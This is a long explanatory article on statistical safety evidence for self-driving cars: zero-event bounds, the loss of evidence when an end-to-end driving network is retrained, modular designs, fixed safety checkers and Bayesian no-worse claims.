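# How much safety evidence survives when an end-to-end driving network is retrained

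## What driven miles show, and about which version

Companies that build self-driving vehicles base much of their case for safety on mileage evidence, meaning the miles a system has driven and the crashes, injuries or deaths recorded over those miles. But the software keeps changing, so most of the miles behind a safety claim may have been driven by versions no longer in use. The problem is greatest when a single neural network does the driving, because further training can change anything the network does. How much of the old record still counts then depends on what changed and on what other evidence connects the old software to the new.

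### End-to-end networks, retraining and releases

Traditional driving software is a chain of separate parts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a typical one. The vehicle collects data from cameras, radar, laser scanners, satellite positioning and maps. It detects and classifies objects and lanes, predicts how other road users will move, generates candidate paths, and converts the chosen path into steering and braking. A separate monitoring channel checks the proposals and can reject one or switch to a minimal-risk fallback. Each part passes a well-defined output to the next, such as a list of objects or a predicted path, and engineers can examine that output separately.

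An end-to-end driving network replaces most of this chain with one neural network, or a set of networks trained jointly, that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train the network instead of writing its driving rules by hand. In the simplest kind of training, they give it recorded driving, measure how far its output is from what the human driver did, and use an algorithm to repeatedly adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. In joint training, the algorithm uses errors in the final path to adjust weights throughout the system, including those that first process the sensor data.

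A version is one fixed set of weights and code, as released to vehicles. Retraining is any further training that changes the weights, from fine-tuning on a few new examples to training from scratch. The network uses the same weights to pass a cyclist at dusk and to merge onto a motorway, so retraining it to correct how it passes cyclists can also change how it merges. That change may be far too small to matter. But while a programmer who edits one rule can list the places where the program uses it, engineers have no such list of the behaviours that retraining might affect.

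Public evidence on how often new versions appear is patchy. Waymo (2023), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, wrote that a single update can resolve a problem from a couple of weeks before. Its example was an incident in very heavy fog in one San Francisco neighbourhood. In the company's tests, a release from shortly afterwards could handle the fog. Cruise's *09.04.23* (2023), a release note from what was then General Motors' robotaxi unit, lists changes to several separately numbered components in one release, including more room for pedestrians, smoother braking at red lights and better handling of steep roads. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026), a market-news item based on one social-media post, Tesla was sending out version 14.3.13 of its Full Self-Driving software in October 2026 with unchanged release notes. An outsider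 cannot tell from unchanged notes whether the company retrained the network or fixed a bug somewhere else.

### The zero-event bound

Suppose a system has driven n miles without a certain type of event, such as a fatal crash. That record makes a high rate of such events implausible, though it does not prove that the rate is zero. A short derivation shows how high a rate must be for the record to make it implausible.

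Let p be the chance of an event in one mile, the same for every mile, with each mile independent of the others. The chance of getting through one mile without an event is 1 − p, and through n miles it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). Now find the rate at which an event-free record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n miles without an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is 3/n per mile, because any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. The numerator is about 0.7 at 50% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. With one event instead of none, the 95% numerator is 4.7.

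The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Over a short distance, an excellent system and a mediocre one will usually both record no events. The 95% confidence level means that a system with a rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing a record this good. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, is the best-known application to driving. Its benchmark was the record of human drivers in the United States in 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The report used the formula C = 1 − Rⁿ, where C is the confidence, R is the chance of a failure-free mile and n is the number of miles, which gives n = ln(1 − C)/ln R. With C at 95% and R at 0.9999999891, n is 275 million miles without a death. The shortcut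 gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is the least demanding calculation in the report because it assumes no failures. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to estimate its failure rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to demonstrate a rate 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. All their figures in the table use 95% confidence.

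| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To bound the rate at the human level, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

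The hundred cars would need 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles, a figure that Jones (2025) called silly in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for system-safety engineers. Jones asked why anyone should assume only a hundred cars, since a hundred thousand, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. He is right that a larger fleet would take less time, but the required mileage is the same. Real fleets have grown considerably since 2016, and Electrek reported in February 2026 that Waymo had logged nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. Even with no deaths, a record of that length would put an upper limit on the estimated death rate of about 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate for 2013. Waymo also accumulated those miles over seven years of service, using many successive versions of its software.

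### Stationarity

The derivation multiplied 1 − p by itself n times, which assumes that p is the same in every mile. Using the result as a forecast also assumes that p will keep that value in future miles. This assumption, called stationarity, means that both the driving system and its mix of roads, weather and traffic stay the same.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) accept constant-rate models of the kind RAND used for an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions, but they expect changes to the learned parts of the system during testing to make such models inapplicable. They allow that the overall failure rate could stay roughly constant while the learned parts change if most of the vehicle's safety comes from a simple conventional subsystem, such as one that brings it to a safe stop. They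 call even this a first approximation, because a changed network makes different mistakes for the subsystem to catch. They also note that a fatal failure in testing would oblige the developer to redesign or update the vehicle, which could make the fatality data obsolete.

Salako and Muhammad define the same condition more narrowly. In their model, every observation must come from a stable pattern of use and from one fixed "operational slice". Their example of a slice is dry daytime driving in a city, at signalled intersections, at 10 to 15 metres per second, on software version 5.2. The version number is part of the definition, so a new release ends the slice even if the streets stay the same. They concede that the model is at best approximate, partly because successive decisions by one vehicle are never quite independent.

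Suppose versions 1 to k drove n₁ to nₖ miles with different event rates p₁ to pₖ, and no event occurred. The probability of this record is e^−(n₁p₁ + … + nₖpₖ), so the 5% criterion caps the sum n₁p₁ + … + nₖpₖ at 3. Dividing by the total mileage gives a valid upper bound on the past average rate across all versions, weighted by the miles each one drove. But the current version's rate could still be as high as 3/nₖ if the earlier versions' rates were close to zero. Without a further assumption about how the rates relate, the earlier miles do not lower the upper bound on the current version's rate.

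### The argument that each update resets the count

Many safety engineers draw a blunt conclusion from this. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Mileage evidence supports a bound on the failure rate only of an unchanged system.
2. Retraining changes the system.
3. So the miles driven before retraining are no evidence about the system after it.

The derivation requires an unchanged system. Retraining does change the system, though the change may range from a fine-tuning run that alters the vehicle's path on one mile in ten million to a new network trained from scratch on different data. These two premises rule out simply adding the old miles to the new ones and applying 3/n to the total. The conclusion claims more, and it needs a further premise, that nothing else known about the two versions connects their failure rates. That premise is open to dispute. If engineers had good grounds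 to hold that the new version fails no more often than the old, the calculation above would bound the new rate using the whole record (the no-worse claims of probability theory make this precise). Those grounds would have to come from something other than the old miles.

Evidence about very rare events is hard to get from driven miles. Suppose a version matches the human-driving rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and retraining introduces a new fatal mistake that occurs once every 50 million miles. The death rate would nearly triple, but a test drive of 5 million miles would have only about a 10% chance of encountering the mistake.

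Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, made the most quoted calculation of how much driving must be repeated after a software change. Writing for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, they put the human rate at one fatality per million hours of driving and argued that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, or one fatality per billion hours, which is about 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. (By the zero-event bound, a billion hours without a death would only cap the rate at three per billion hours, so demonstrating the stated target would take some 90 billion miles.) They wrote that if a developer then changes one line of the planning code, the testing must start over, because no one can know whether the change has created a failure that was absent from the first 30 billion miles.

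They confined the reset to planning and control. Other drivers react to what the vehicle does, so recordings of past traffic cannot show how those drivers would have reacted to a different plan. They considered sensing mostly free of this problem, since developers can validate it offline against large sets of labelled recordings. That exemption is hard to apply to an end-to-end driving network, because the weights that interpret the camera image are trained together with those that choose the path.

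Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors also rejected simulation as a substitute for driven miles. A simulator may predict the old driving policy's accident rate almost perfectly and still not model a rare case, with a probability of one in a hundred million, in which an odd manoeuvre by the new policy confuses human drivers and causes a crash. Its accuracy for the old policy therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy for the new one. The co-authors had an interest in the outcome, because the paper proposes their own alternative to mileage, a set of formal rules for careful driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. That interest doesn't invalidate their reasoning about simulators, but it is a reason to scrutinize their claim that changing a single line of code resets the mileage count to zero.

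Koopman (2025), in the same mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, is more careful. Koopman, who has written two books on the subject, listed objections to reading the RAND calculation as proof of acceptable safety. His first was that each software update, and there may be one every week, "potentially invalidates previous experience". The word "potentially" leaves room for a developer to show that a particular update did not. He said the same of every change in the operating environment, so a safety record could become outdated even if the software never changed. He also objected that human crash rates vary widely with circumstances, and that a company has an incentive to choose whichever baseline makes its vehicles look safest.

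The most absolute claim came two days later, when Chambers (2025) argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any change to a line of code or a neural network parameter invalidates every safety claim based on operating hours. By this standard, even the smallest fine-tuning run would invalidate a record of any length. He cited the Cloudflare outage of July 2019, in which one faulty firewall rule took down a large part of the internet. The outage proves that a tiny change can have enormous effects, but it is no evidence that most changes do, let alone every change, as his claim requires.

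Developers reassess a system when it changes instead of assuming that the old approval carries over. According to *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo evaluates safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms with the same kind of analysis that established the system's initial readiness, using twelve acceptance criteria. This practice is compatible with the reset argument but does not depend on it, since reviewers may still give weight to how earlier versions performed.

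### What the idealised calculation is still good for

Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, and one of Zhao's co-authors, defended the RAND calculation in the same discussion, in a message that Jones quotes. He agreed with Koopman that the assumptions of invariance are normally wrong, but said a claim can still be checked against the best possible case, in which nothing ever changes and every mile counts in full. If the record cannot support the claim even then, the claim is certainly excessive. Strigini thought this check worthwhile because people still announce great levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

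The calculation can refute a claim of safety but cannot confirm one. If a company says that 50 million death-free miles prove it beats human drivers on fatalities, the calculation refutes this regardless of which software versions drove them, because that mileage can at best put a ceiling of 6 per 100 million miles on the fatality rate. With 500 million death-free miles, the calculation no longer refutes the claim, and the main question is whether those miles describe the present version.

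In a reply that Chambers quotes, Strigini also distinguished assessing past safety from predicting future safety. Statistics show that most large airliner types turned out to have low accident rates. The hard problem for aviation regulators is judging, at certification, whether a new type will also have a low rate or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design. A pooled record, which adds up mileage from several versions as if they were one system, is good enough for assessing past safety. But a company has to predict safety again each time it releases a retrained network.

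His other point was that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand. Zhao and colleagues quantified this with conservative Bayesian inference, a method that finds the worst result consistent with a few stated beliefs. An assessor who is already 90% sure, from other evidence, that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million death-free miles, rather than 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million. Retraining a network may cast doubt on the prior belief as well as on the mileage.

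### A year of driving under the reset

A hypothetical fleet illustrates how much safety evidence each reset discards. It drives 4 million miles a week, has no fatal crash all year, and receives a newly retrained network every six weeks.

Under the strict reset, each version has only its own miles. After six weeks without a death, a version has driven 24 million miles, and the upper bound on its death rate is 3 divided by 24 million, or 12.5 per 100 million miles. That is more than eleven times the human benchmark. The version never gets a tighter bound, because it is then replaced by a successor that starts with no miles and no useful bound. If the operator could treat a year without a death as the record of one system, the 208 million pooled miles would give a bound of about 1.4 per 100 million, nearly nine times smaller.

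A single death raises the bound for the version that was driving to about 20 deaths per 100 million miles, and the pooled bound to 2.3.

Retraining loses less of the evidence about more frequent events. By RAND's calculation, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that a version's injury rate is no higher than the human rate, and a version would drive that far in its first week. A real fleet is unlikely to go that long without an injury, so it is more useful to calculate how large an improvement each record could demonstrate. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, with the same 95% confidence and 80% chance of detection, one version's 24 million miles would be enough to show a reported-crash rate about 31% below the human rate and an injury rate about 43% below. The pooled year could show smaller improvements, of roughly 12% and 18%. If a system is much safer than human drivers,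 one version can therefore drive enough miles to show this for crashes, but those miles would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

To collect 275 million miles on one version in six weeks, the fleet would have to drive about 46 million miles a week, more than eleven times its current weekly mileage. The operator could instead freeze the software for 69 weeks, but then a fault discovered in the third week would stay on the road for more than a year.

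## What a modular system keeps after an update and a single network does not

Engineers usually know which parts the software has, what passes between them and which part an update replaced. This can justify keeping some of the old safety evidence, and how much depends on the design. The reset argument leaves out this knowledge and treats the vehicle as a black box with a single event rate, so a change to any part calls all the old evidence into question.

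### The same update in two designs

Take a chain of four parts: perception, prediction, planning and control. Each has a specification, such as reporting every pedestrian within 50 metres and placing them to within a metre. Let qᵢ be the chance per mile that part i breaks its specification although its inputs are good, and suppose that the vehicle never causes a crash while every part meets its specification. Behind every crash there is then an earliest failure, in a part whose inputs were still good, so the chance of a crash cannot exceed the sum of the parts' contributions:

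P(crash in a mile) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄.

Suppose tests have bounded the four terms at 6, 2, 3 and 1 per million miles, or 12 in all, and the developer then replaces the perception network. The last three bounds still hold, but the developer has to re-establish the first and check that the new output has the format, timing and coordinates that the next part requires. An end-to-end driving network has only one term, its overall crash rate, so a developer who retrains it for the same purpose has to bound that whole rate again.

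A modular system's perception network can be tested on recorded miles, but a network that also chooses the path cannot. The modular design does not reduce the number of miles needed, however. By the zero-event bound, demonstrating a limit of 12 events per million miles for the whole network takes 250,000 event-free miles, while demonstrating a limit of 6 for perception takes 500,000. Adding the separate bounds also lowers the guaranteed confidence, since four bounds at 95% each guarantee only 80% for their total.

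Software engineers made the same argument long before self-driving cars. In *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability*, Wang and Tang model a program's reliability using the failure histories of its components. When one component changes, they re-measure it and reuse the figures for the rest, whereas modeling the program as a black box would require retesting all of it. Their example assumes that the components interact as before.

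Much larger savings are possible when parts back each other up. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. They call the attempt to prove a finished vehicle safe by field testing alone the "approval trap". In their illustration, three sensors vote and the vehicle brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times, which gives estimated miss rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the chance that the vote fails is

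p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

BMW would need about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data, to reach the same estimate while treating the system as a black box.

Suppose BMW retrained the network behind the first sensor and discarded all evidence about it. With no data, the same estimation method puts that sensor's miss rate at 1/2, and the formula gives the vote a failure rate of about 1 in 400. That is far worse than before, but the estimate for a black box with no data would be 1/2. If the new network then detected the pedestrian in all 1,000 recorded encounters, the vote's estimated failure rate would return to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ without any new driving. These estimates assume that the sensors' misses are independent, and retraining can change that.

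### Tracing a change through the safety argument

Engineers decide which evidence to redo by using change-impact analysis, which traces what a change can affect. The method in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) links each goal in the safety case to the design model that its evidence came from. After a change, engineers follow the links and classify each goal as valid, invalid or uncertain. They then prioritize repairs by cost and importance, and choose between a new proof, a simulation and a manual review. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) reviews several alternative methods, and the model-based ones also depend on links between parts of the system and parts of the argument.

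In an end-to-end driving network, every safety goal links to the same weights, whether the goal is yielding to cyclists, stopping at red lights or keeping a safe distance. After any fine-tuning run, the analysis would correctly mark all of these goals uncertain, but this doesn't help engineers choose what to retest.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, suggests that minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, while changes to core behaviour may call for a renewed evaluation of the system. This is sensible, but a developer must know which behaviours a fine-tuning run changed before calling it minor. The size of the change in the weights is a poor guide, because a small change can reverse a close decision between braking and steering around an obstacle. As late as October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled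 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) said that researchers still had to develop principled rules for how evidence should evolve with a changing system.

### Where modular evidence leaks

The sum above kept the planning term fixed while perception changed, but in practice engineers tune a planner to the perception it receives, including its errors. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues based on experience at Google, gives an early statement of this problem as the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle refers primarily to the inputs of a single model. If the distribution of one input shifts, training may change the weight the model gives to all the others. The paper also describes the problem between models. If one model's output is miscalibrated, a second model that uses it has probably fitted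 itself to the error, and silently correcting the first can make the second perform worse.

Suppose an old perception network reports stopped cars as 5% closer than they are, and engineers adjust the planner until the vehicle stops comfortably. The planner starts braking at a reported distance of 57 metres, when the stopped car is actually 60 metres away. A new, accurate network reports 57 metres when the car is 57 metres away, so the vehicle starts braking three metres later. This reduces the safety margin, even though perception has improved and the planner hasn't changed.

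Research on simulated driving gives reason to take such cases seriously. *EMPERROR* (2024) starts from the observation that an object detector's errors are specific to its architecture and weights. Its method imitates a given detector's errors and searches for plausible ones that push a planner towards unsafe paths. A planner that withstands the errors of one detector may therefore fail with those of the next. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) describes the top entry in a simulated driving challenge, whose developers swapped modules one at a time for perfect versions fed by the simulator. As they added rules to their planner, its performance came to depend more on accurate perception, and a perception error could bring the vehicle to a halt. (How much real perception updates alter driving is a question for retraining experiments.)

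A new perception module therefore means that the planning term has to be reassessed too, unless the planner's evidence covers every input that the specification permits. Werling and colleagues come close to such coverage. They define ranges for the error in an object's position and speed, and assume the worst error within those ranges during validation. If a retrained detector stays inside the ranges, the evidence for the parts that use its output still holds. However, the vehicle drives more cautiously, because it has to leave room for errors that a good detector rarely makes.

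Even a leaky interface is useful, because an unchanged planner will compute the same path in any recorded scene where the old and new perception modules give the same output, so engineers can concentrate on the scenes where the outputs differ.

### Intermediate outputs, frozen layers and adapters

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), finds that many influential end-to-end designs keep intermediate outputs, such as maps of occupied space and representations of individual objects. Engineers can examine these and measure whether retraining made object detection worse. But developers train these outputs together with the final path, and the planning layers may also use internal features that have no plain meaning. Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), list "sensor embeddings" alongside objects in the company's driving model. An embedding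 is a string of numbers that a network has learned to use as a summary, and there is no specification to test it against. Two versions of a network could therefore detect the same objects and still plan different paths.

Freezing some layers preserves part of the evidence exactly. Write the network as h(g(x)), where g turns sensor data x into features and h turns features into a path. If developers freeze g and retrain only h, every scene produces the same features as before. Any test of what those features contain, such as how reliably they indicate a pedestrian, remains valid, but the driving record does not, because the new h can turn the same features into a different path. If developers freeze h and retrain g, the frozen layers receive features unlike those they were fitted to. A modular planner has the same problem when the perception module is retrained, but developers can check its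 inputs against a specification, which the network's features lack.

An adapter is a small trainable addition to an otherwise frozen network. Removing it restores the old network exactly, so an update is easy to undo, but while it is in place it can change the output in any scene. The old network's driving evidence still applies only where the adapter contributes exactly zero. A developer could arrange this with, for instance, a switch that activates the adapter only in heavy fog. In clear weather the vehicle would then produce exactly the old network's outputs, and the clear-weather record would still apply as long as the switch worked. The sum would need another term for switch failures.

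Developers who add a new adapter at every release would run into what Sculley and colleagues call a correction cascade. Each correction depends on the model beneath it, and eventually improving any one component can make the whole system worse.

### A checker that stays fixed

The main design remedy is to base much of the safety evidence on a part that developers do not retrain. A separately built checker examines each path the network proposes and, if the path is unsafe, blocks it or switches to a fallback. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a related, earlier arrangement in the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller together with a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The general form is the Simplex architecture. Its designers work out the set of states from which a simple, carefully tested controller can always recover,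 and that controller takes over at the edge of the set.

BMW's voting sensors have this role. In the design that Werling and colleagues describe, a "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving, and the emergency brake acts only if that channel responds too weakly. The comfort channel is therefore not safety-critical, and retraining it would leave the tests of the brake intact. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) similarly places a simple perception path without AI beside the learned one. The worked example in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows machine learning in a sensor that feeds the checker but not in the guards, which decide whether to intervene, because machine learning might make the guards' behaviour impossible to verify.

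Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) argue in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that a checker's coverage, the share of hazards it averts, depends on the mix of hazards, which in turn depends on the network. Retraining the network can therefore change the coverage even if the checker stays the same. The crash rate equals the rate at which the network creates hazards multiplied by the share that the checker fails to avert, so a developer who measures coverage once in simulation, and only the hazard rate after each retraining, may get the crash rate wrong.

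A hypothetical network shows how the shortcut fails. All figures except the percentages are per million miles.

| Hazard | Hazards, old network | Hazards, new network | Share averted by checker | Crashes, old network | Crashes, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 95 | 10 | 99% | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Vehicle cutting in from the side | 5 | 8 | 20% | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 95% (old), 64% (new) | 4.95 | 6.5 |

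The new network creates 82% fewer hazards, but the vehicle crashes more often. A developer who assumed coverage was still 95% would have predicted about 0.9 crashes per million miles, roughly a seventh of the true rate.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulator. They trained an end-to-end controller, saved its weights at successive stages, and ran each version through the same scenarios. They then replayed the recorded runs with a lidar-based safety monitor, enabling its emergency brake only in the last two seconds before a crash so that an earlier false alarm could not change the run. They found that further training could lower the monitor's coverage, and that it could make the controller safer on its own but the vehicle as a whole less safe. The experiment shows that the effect exists, but the controllers were immature and the vehicle primitive, so it does not indicate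 how common the effect is in commercial fleets.

The evidence about the checker itself survives. Its code has not changed, so it responds to the same inputs as before, and the 99% and 20% in the table still hold if the hazards within each row are still of the same nature. The developer has to measure again how often the new network produces each kind of hazard, but this takes fewer miles than measuring the crash rate because hazards are more frequent than crashes. It is harder to rule out a kind of hazard that the checker handles badly and the new network has not yet produced, because n miles without one are still consistent with a rate as high as 3/n per mile.

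False alarms also need to be counted again after retraining. A retrained network may learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that trigger the checker's emergency brake, and hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Terrosi and colleagues mention this risk but did not simulate it.

### When the checker shares sensors with the network

The chance that the network and the checker fail in the same scene is the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance term, which is zero if the failures are independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) points out that testing redundant neural networks separately is enough only if they fail independently. If the network and the checker each fail in one scene in a thousand, independent failures would coincide once in a million scenes, but failures with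 a correlation of 0.1 would coincide about once in ten thousand.

A dirty camera lens can correlate the network's failures with the checker's if both rely on the camera, and so can similar training data. Retraining can also raise the correlation while lowering the network's own failure rate, if the mistakes that remain are ones the checker shares. Sculley and colleagues observed the same effect in groups of models that vote.

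Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence by assuming that any two of their three sensing systems fail together at most c times as often as independent systems would. If each system misses a danger with probability at most p, and reports a false one with probability at most p, a majority vote makes a mistake of either kind with probability at most 6cp². They argue from this bound that about 10⁵ hours of recordings can support a target of one safety-critical sensing error in 10⁹ hours. In the example with a correlation of 0.1, c is about 100, and much of the saving in data disappears. They argue that c is small for physical reasons, since bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. An argument about sensors survives retraining better than a measured correlation between two particular networks, but it does not rule out mistakes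 that the networks share for other reasons.

If the checker has its own sensors and simple perception, the difficulty is instead making it both accurate and simple enough to verify. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional checker cannot be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and also prevent the collisions it could prevent, as they want it to. In snow, a lidar checker that reacts to a few nearby reflections will brake for snowflakes, while one that waits for many may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle is probably too complex to verify.

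In their own design, the main system does the difficult work of selecting lidar readings as evidence that the road ahead is clear, and the checker only tests whether that evidence suffices. The sensor signs each reading to prevent forgery. The verification of the checker still holds after retraining, but the network may become more or less likely to assemble acceptable evidence, which would change how often the vehicle has to stop. A faulty lidar would still mislead both the main system and the checker.

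Sometimes the checker takes its inputs from the network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves that a safety layer can use a learned component's output and keep its formal guarantee if an independence condition holds. Its example is lane detection, which the vehicle needs to drive safely whether or not the safety layer uses it. The guarantee does not cover lane detection failures, so the developer still has to validate that component after every update. A checker that relied on the retrained network's list of obstacles would provide weaker assurance, because its inputs would change even though its code did not.

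### How Mobileye and Waymo describe their systems

Mobileye's public descriptions are closest to the modular ideal. *Compound AI* (2025) describes perception, planning and actuation as layers that the company develops and refines independently, although it also uses some end-to-end learning. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules are written formulas, so retraining doesn't change them. But the rules depend on perception for the positions of other vehicles, and retraining does change perception. According to *True Redundancy*, the camera channel and the radar-lidar channel each build a complete model of the surroundings, which limits what the two share.

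For decisions that a majority vote cannot settle, such as where the lane lies, Mobileye uses a primary system, a guardian that checks whether the primary's answer is valid, and a fallback for when it is not. If each fails with probability at most ε, independently of the others, the combination fails with probability of order ε². After Mobileye retrains the primary, the tests of the fallback's accuracy remain valid, but Mobileye would have to measure again how often the guardian approves the primary's mistakes, because those mistakes are new.

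Waymo has moved towards fewer and larger models. In August 2026 its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that view. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes Waymo's own safeguard, an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer is also AI-based, and Waymo does not state there whether it stays the same when the driving models change. If Waymo retrains both for one release, the old test results no longer apply to either.

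Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driver, a simulator and a "critic" that grades the driving, all built on one foundation model. An update to that model could change both the driving and the tools used to test it. To compare two versions of the driver fairly, Waymo would need to test both with the same simulator and critic.

### Changing everything except the network

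*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that freezes the weights of existing end-to-end driving models and improves the software around them instead of retraining them. The software has skills for merging, passing obstacles and obeying traffic rules, and rules for when a skill takes over the steering or the speed. Coding agents revised these skills and rules after studying records of earlier drives. On Longest6, a set of 36 simulated routes that the researchers reserved for evaluation, AutoMoT's driving score rose from 25 on its own to 36, 44 and 52 over three stages. A second model, SimLingo, went from 22 to 47.

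The scores more than doubled even though no weight in either model changed. A mileage record for AutoMoT alone would have described the third-stage system badly, and equally unrestricted changes to the surrounding software could have made the driving worse. The frozen network still computes the same output from the same input, but the new software alters some of its inputs, overrides some of its outputs, and does not run it on more than 71% of control steps.

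Engineers have more information for change-impact analysis when they update ROSE-Drive than when they retrain a single network. For example, crossings and merges share one planner, so engineers know that revising it can affect both. Where no skill has taken control of the steering or the speed, the driving model's output remains the default, although the system may reuse an earlier path instead of requesting a new one. A theorem in probability theory supports giving credit for added protection, but ROSE-Drive's skills also steer and set the speed in ordinary traffic, where the old network might have driven safely by itself.

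## What probability theory allows an old record to say about a new version

Engineers who have added an emergency brake or repaired a known fault have reason to believe that the new version fails no more often than the old one. This belief, called a no-worse claim, is rarely certain, so an assessor has to decide how much of the old record to count as evidence for the new version.

Other industries already rely on claims that a new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, cite French railway law, which requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to its predecessor, and the United States procedure for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They knew of no case in which anyone had stated their confidence in such a claim as a number.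 Aghazadeh Chakherlou's doctoral thesis, *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* (2024), points out that guidelines that admit evidence from before a change also don't specify how much weight to give it. The thesis was written at City St George's, University of London, where researchers have developed most of the relevant mathematics.

### Two unknown rates and one claim about them

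Call the old version A and the new one B, and let X_A and X_B be their chances of an event, such as a fatal crash, in one mile. Both are unknown. A Bayesian assessor describes this uncertainty with a joint prior, a probability distribution over all possible pairs of values, chosen before looking at the mileage. The no-worse claim is a statement about that prior:

P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ.

If φ is 0.9, the assessor believes there is a 10% chance that B has a higher overall event rate than A. φ does not specify how much higher that rate might be. It is also not the share of situations that B handles at least as well as A, because B can be worse at merging and still have no higher overall rate if it improves at least as much elsewhere.

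Suppose A drives n_A miles and B drives n_B miles, all without an event. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each pair (x_A, x_B) by the chance that two such versions would produce this record, (1 − x_A)^n_A × (1 − x_B)^n_B, and rescales the products to sum to one. The assessor's confidence that B meets a required bound p is the total probability of the pairs in which x_B is at most p.

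Hardly anyone has enough evidence to specify a full joint prior. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by taking the worst case over all priors that fit a few beliefs. Take a single version first, and suppose that the assessor believes with probability θ that its event rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. (Event-free miles would soon rule out a rate far above p, so a rate that barely misses the requirement is the hardest to exclude.) After n event-free miles this gives

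confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The formula is easier to use as odds, which start at θ to 1 − θ. Driving n miles without an event multiplies them by about e^((p − ε)n). Suppose the requirement p is 10⁻⁸, or one event per 100 million miles, which is close to the human fatality rate, and the goal ε is 10⁻⁹. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence has even odds and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95%. That takes ln 19 / (9 × 10⁻⁹), or about 327 million event-free miles.

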